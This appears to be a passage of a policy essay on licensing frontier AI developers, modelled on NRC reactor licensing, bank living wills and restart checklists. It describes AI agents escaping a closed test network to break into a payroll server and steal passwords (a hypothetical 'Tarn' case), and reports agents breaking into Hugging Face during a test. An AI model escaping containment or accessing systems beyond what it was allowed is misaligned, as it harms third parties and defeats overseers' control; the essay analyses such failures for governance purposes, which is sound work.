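A regulator could split a developer's licence into separate permissions to train a model, use it inside the company, and release it to the public. The NRC's traditional system is a precedent, since it required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes adapting this system, and the American approval systems for aircraft and medicines, to AI. Under its scheme, a developer would have to make the safety case for releasing a model before starting to develop it.

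Separate permissions would help most with the problem of dependence. If Tarn's agents were dangerous inside the company, the regulator could stop Tarn from training and using new models while its customers kept the old ones. Tarn's models would fall behind its rivals' within months, and its customers would gradually leave. Customers such as hospitals would have time to switch suppliers instead of losing their software overnight.

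Developers have begun to separate these stages themselves. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. An AI that helps build its successor could speed up each round of development, so he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor.

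The weakness of Anthropic's 14-day rule is its unclear boundaries. The rule exempts safety work, and as Tech Trenches complains, the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. Much research could count as either safety work or forbidden research. An inspector can see whether a nuclear reactor is running, but to tell whether a model is doing forbidden research, she would have to read what it was working on.

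American developers might also argue that a model's answers are speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring approval before they are published. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that even if courts treated the answers as speech, an approval process would have enough legal safeguards to survive a First Amendment challenge. No court appears to have tested that. A rule about a company's internal use of agents looks legally safer than one about release, because it restricts the company's conduct rather than what it publishes.

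### Licences that expire, and restarts that need approval

A developer's licence could expire after, say, two years, and the company would have to show that it deserved a new one. American reactor licences expire too, but only after decades, which is too long to catch a decline. With short terms, however, a slow regulator could end up extending the licence of a company it distrusted, because Section 558(c) of Title 5, the American law on withdrawing licences, keeps a licence in force while the agency considers a renewal request that arrived on time. Refusing to renew would also cut off the same customers as revoking, so a regulator reluctant to revoke would probably also be reluctant to refuse renewal, and renewal would become a formality.

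Requiring approval to restart, as the NRC did with FirstEnergy after Davis-Besse, seems more promising. The Fable suspension worked in a similar way. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, and says researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong" (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The government then lifted the controls.

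This has serious gaps as a model for a licensing system. Commerce published no conditions in advance, and *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes what followed as informal negotiation. The new filter also dealt mainly with one technique. The public learned that Anthropic had fixed the reported problem, but not how the government would have judged one that was harder to fix. At Davis-Besse, the NRC panel worked from a written restart checklist, a better practice that an AI regulator could easily copy.

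### Fixed triggers

Congress could list events that oblige the regulator to act, much as a red finding moves a reactor to Column 4. This would spare officials a difficult decision under pressure and stop them from closing a company because they disliked its chief executive. It would partly answer Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objected that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about ensuring that the officials who could switch it off were trustworthy too (Freedom Bunker).

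It is hard to choose which events should trigger intervention. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Representative Lieu and a colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but as written it would apparently not have covered that incident.

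Triggers also work poorly for gradual decline, because each small failure falls below the threshold. The NRC's old rule on accumulated white findings addressed this problem, but the commissioners dropped it. The people with the power to rewrite any other trigger could drop it too if they no longer wanted it.

According to Ya Libnan, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each developer proving its safeguards before it passes the next limit. This trigger is based on ability instead of harm, so it would act earlier than a count of casualties. But it depends on measuring a model's abilities before it is widely used, and on companies being willing to report results that would stop their work.

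### Resident inspectors

METR's team inside Anthropic is the nearest equivalent in AI to the NRC's resident inspectors, but its independence is disputed. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says Anthropic is paying its other evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

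Company funding doesn't in itself disqualify an overseer. Reactor operators pay for most of the NRC's budget through fees, but Congress requires the fees, and operators can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. Hatz writes that some researchers favour having private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while government staff test the models' most dangerous abilities themselves. That would help with the shortage of people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies.

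Inspectors on site can still miss things, as the NRC's did at Davis-Besse.

### Plans for closing a company

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued badly run banks because closing them would have hurt everyone else. They may soon have the same problem with AI developers. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the largest banks to write plans, often called living wills, for failing in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If they jointly reject one, they can limit the bank's growth or make it hold more capital, and eventually they can order it to sell parts of the business. Under this power, in December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units and from buying non-bank companies until it fixed its plan.

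A living will for an AI developer would have to identify which customers would be in danger if the service stopped and how much notice they would need. It would also have to specify who would run the existing models in the meantime, who would guard or delete the weights, and how that work would be funded. The NRC makes reactor operators set money aside for dismantling their plants, and a developer could likewise pay in advance for a year of security staff.

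Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. If Anthropic lost its licence, a regulator could let one of them keep serving customers with the existing models while no new ones were trained. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC a similar power over a reactor whose licence has been revoked. The handover would be much easier for AI models than for a reactor, which needs its existing crew to keep it cool.

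Revoking a licence would also make the largest companies larger. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their failed rivals unless regulators act first, as he thinks happened with the railways. He is writing about a financial crash, but a revocation would have the same effect. If Tarn's customers moved to Google, the regulator would find Google's licence harder to withdraw later.

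Banking also shows that authorities may not use a closure plan they have prepared. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had prepared for its orderly closure, but they arranged a takeover by its bigger rival UBS instead because they feared what the untried plan would do to the markets. A developer's plan would need rehearsals, such as moving a tenth of its customers to another company for a week, and developers would resist them. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse the rescue requests that would follow a collapse, and a rehearsed plan would make refusing easier.

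### A break-in at Tarn

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law and Tarn holds all three permissions. While Tarn is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a closed network, the agents get out, break into a payroll company's server and copy 3,000 people's passwords. The payroll company notices and calls the regulator, which responds in five steps.

1. It sends extra inspectors. For this it needs only proof that Tarn's agents were responsible, which it gets by matching the payroll company's logs with Tarn's. The inspectors find 700 unread alarms. Eleven came from the agents that broke in, and the first is nine days older than the break-in.
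2. It writes down Tarn's commitments in a letter. It needs to know the cause, and the eleven alarms supply it. Tarn promises to check every alarm within a day and to keep its agents off the internet until it can.
3. It issues a binding order, for which it needs a broken promise. Two months later inspectors pick 60 alarms at random and find that nine waited longer than a day. The order turns the one-day limit into a legal duty and caps the number of agents that Tarn may run.
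4. It suspends Tarn's permissions to train models and to use them internally. It now has to show that it no longer has reasonable assurance that Tarn can control its agents. A second escape would be enough, or the discovery that Tarn runs agents that its monitoring doesn't cover. Customers keep the released models unless inspectors find the same fault in them.
5. It revokes the licence. It needs evidence that Tarn's managers can't or won't put things right, such as falsified alarm records or repeated failures to qualify for a restart. In practice it also needs a rehearsed plan for the customers, because politicians will ask about them first.

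For the restart test after step 4, the regulator could stage 60 escapes without warning and require Tarn's staff to catch them all within a day. If they did, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in twenty. To be equally confident that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred, it would need about 300 staged escapes and no misses. The test would measure whether the staff are paying attention, which was the original fault, but not whether the agents could disguise an escape that nobody had thought to stage.

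The first three steps might take four months, and Tarn could train another model in that time. If the agents had broken into a hospital and shut down equipment, the regulator should go straight to step 4 and collect evidence afterwards.

The regulator would probably stop at step 4. By then Tarn's new agents are no longer running and its customers still have their service, so most of the danger is gone with little harm to the public, as it was while Davis-Besse sat idle. Revocation would also take the weights away from managers the regulator no longer trusts. That would matter little if Tarn was merely overwhelmed, but a great deal if the managers had lied about the alarms.

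### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, oppose licensing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly and worked to some extent only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, its techniques are well known, and rivals catch up within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to control the leading models, then the open ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. They would rather governments strengthened society's resilience to attacks, for example by paying people who report software flaws or screening orders for synthetic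 DNA.

This argument is strong against licensing meant to keep AI out of the wrong hands, but much weaker against licensing meant to make a company control its own agents. Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harm that hasn't happened, it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. None of these applies to the Tarn case, because the break-in had happened, Tarn's agents did it, and Congress had passed the law. Resilience would have helped too, since better security at the payroll company might have kept the agents out, but it can be combined with licensing.

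Their point about cost does apply to Tarn. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, licensing only a handful of giant companies would miss most of the danger, and licensing everyone would be the kind of expansion they fear. For now, training is getting more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that if current trends continue, the largest training runs will use five gigawatts by 2030. That is roughly the output of five plants the size of Marlow Bay, so a regulator could hardly overlook them.

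Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, an AI Now Institute report, that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to serve AI. They list efforts to loosen long-established approaches to safety and acceptable risk, and to use AI to speed up licensing. If they are right, people who want to copy nuclear licensing are copying a system that is giving way to the AI industry. The NRC's inspection cuts of 2026 fit this account, although the agency gave improved plant safety as the main reason. The argument doesn't show that nuclear licensing worked badly in the past, but it suggests that a young AI regulator, with fewer established rules and richer companies to deal with, would come under at least as much pressure.

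AI Now also explains, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, that a nuclear operator must show it will adequately control its plant's risks over the plant's whole life. No frontier developer could honestly claim this about its models today. Altman and Brockman themselves warn that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". A regulator that took the nuclear standard literally would have to refuse every applicant. Otherwise it would be issuing licences on a promise it knew nobody could keep, and when something went wrong it would struggle to explain why it had granted the licence. This seems the most serious objection. A regulator could avoid part of it by licensing only what developers can demonstrate now, such as control over today's agents, and requiring a new case for each more capable model.

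Researchers disagree about how useful the comparison is. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, although it compares AI disasters with reactor meltdowns and concedes that the likelihood of AI disasters is less clear. Hatz found that most criticism concerns differences between AI and nuclear technology: software is intangible, AI changes faster, and private companies dominated AI from early on, whereas states controlled nuclear technology at first. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that wouldn't work for AI. For example, a nuclear regulator may leave a licence in place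 because someone has to look after the spent fuel pool, but a regulator that did the same for a failing AI developer would have to give another reason.
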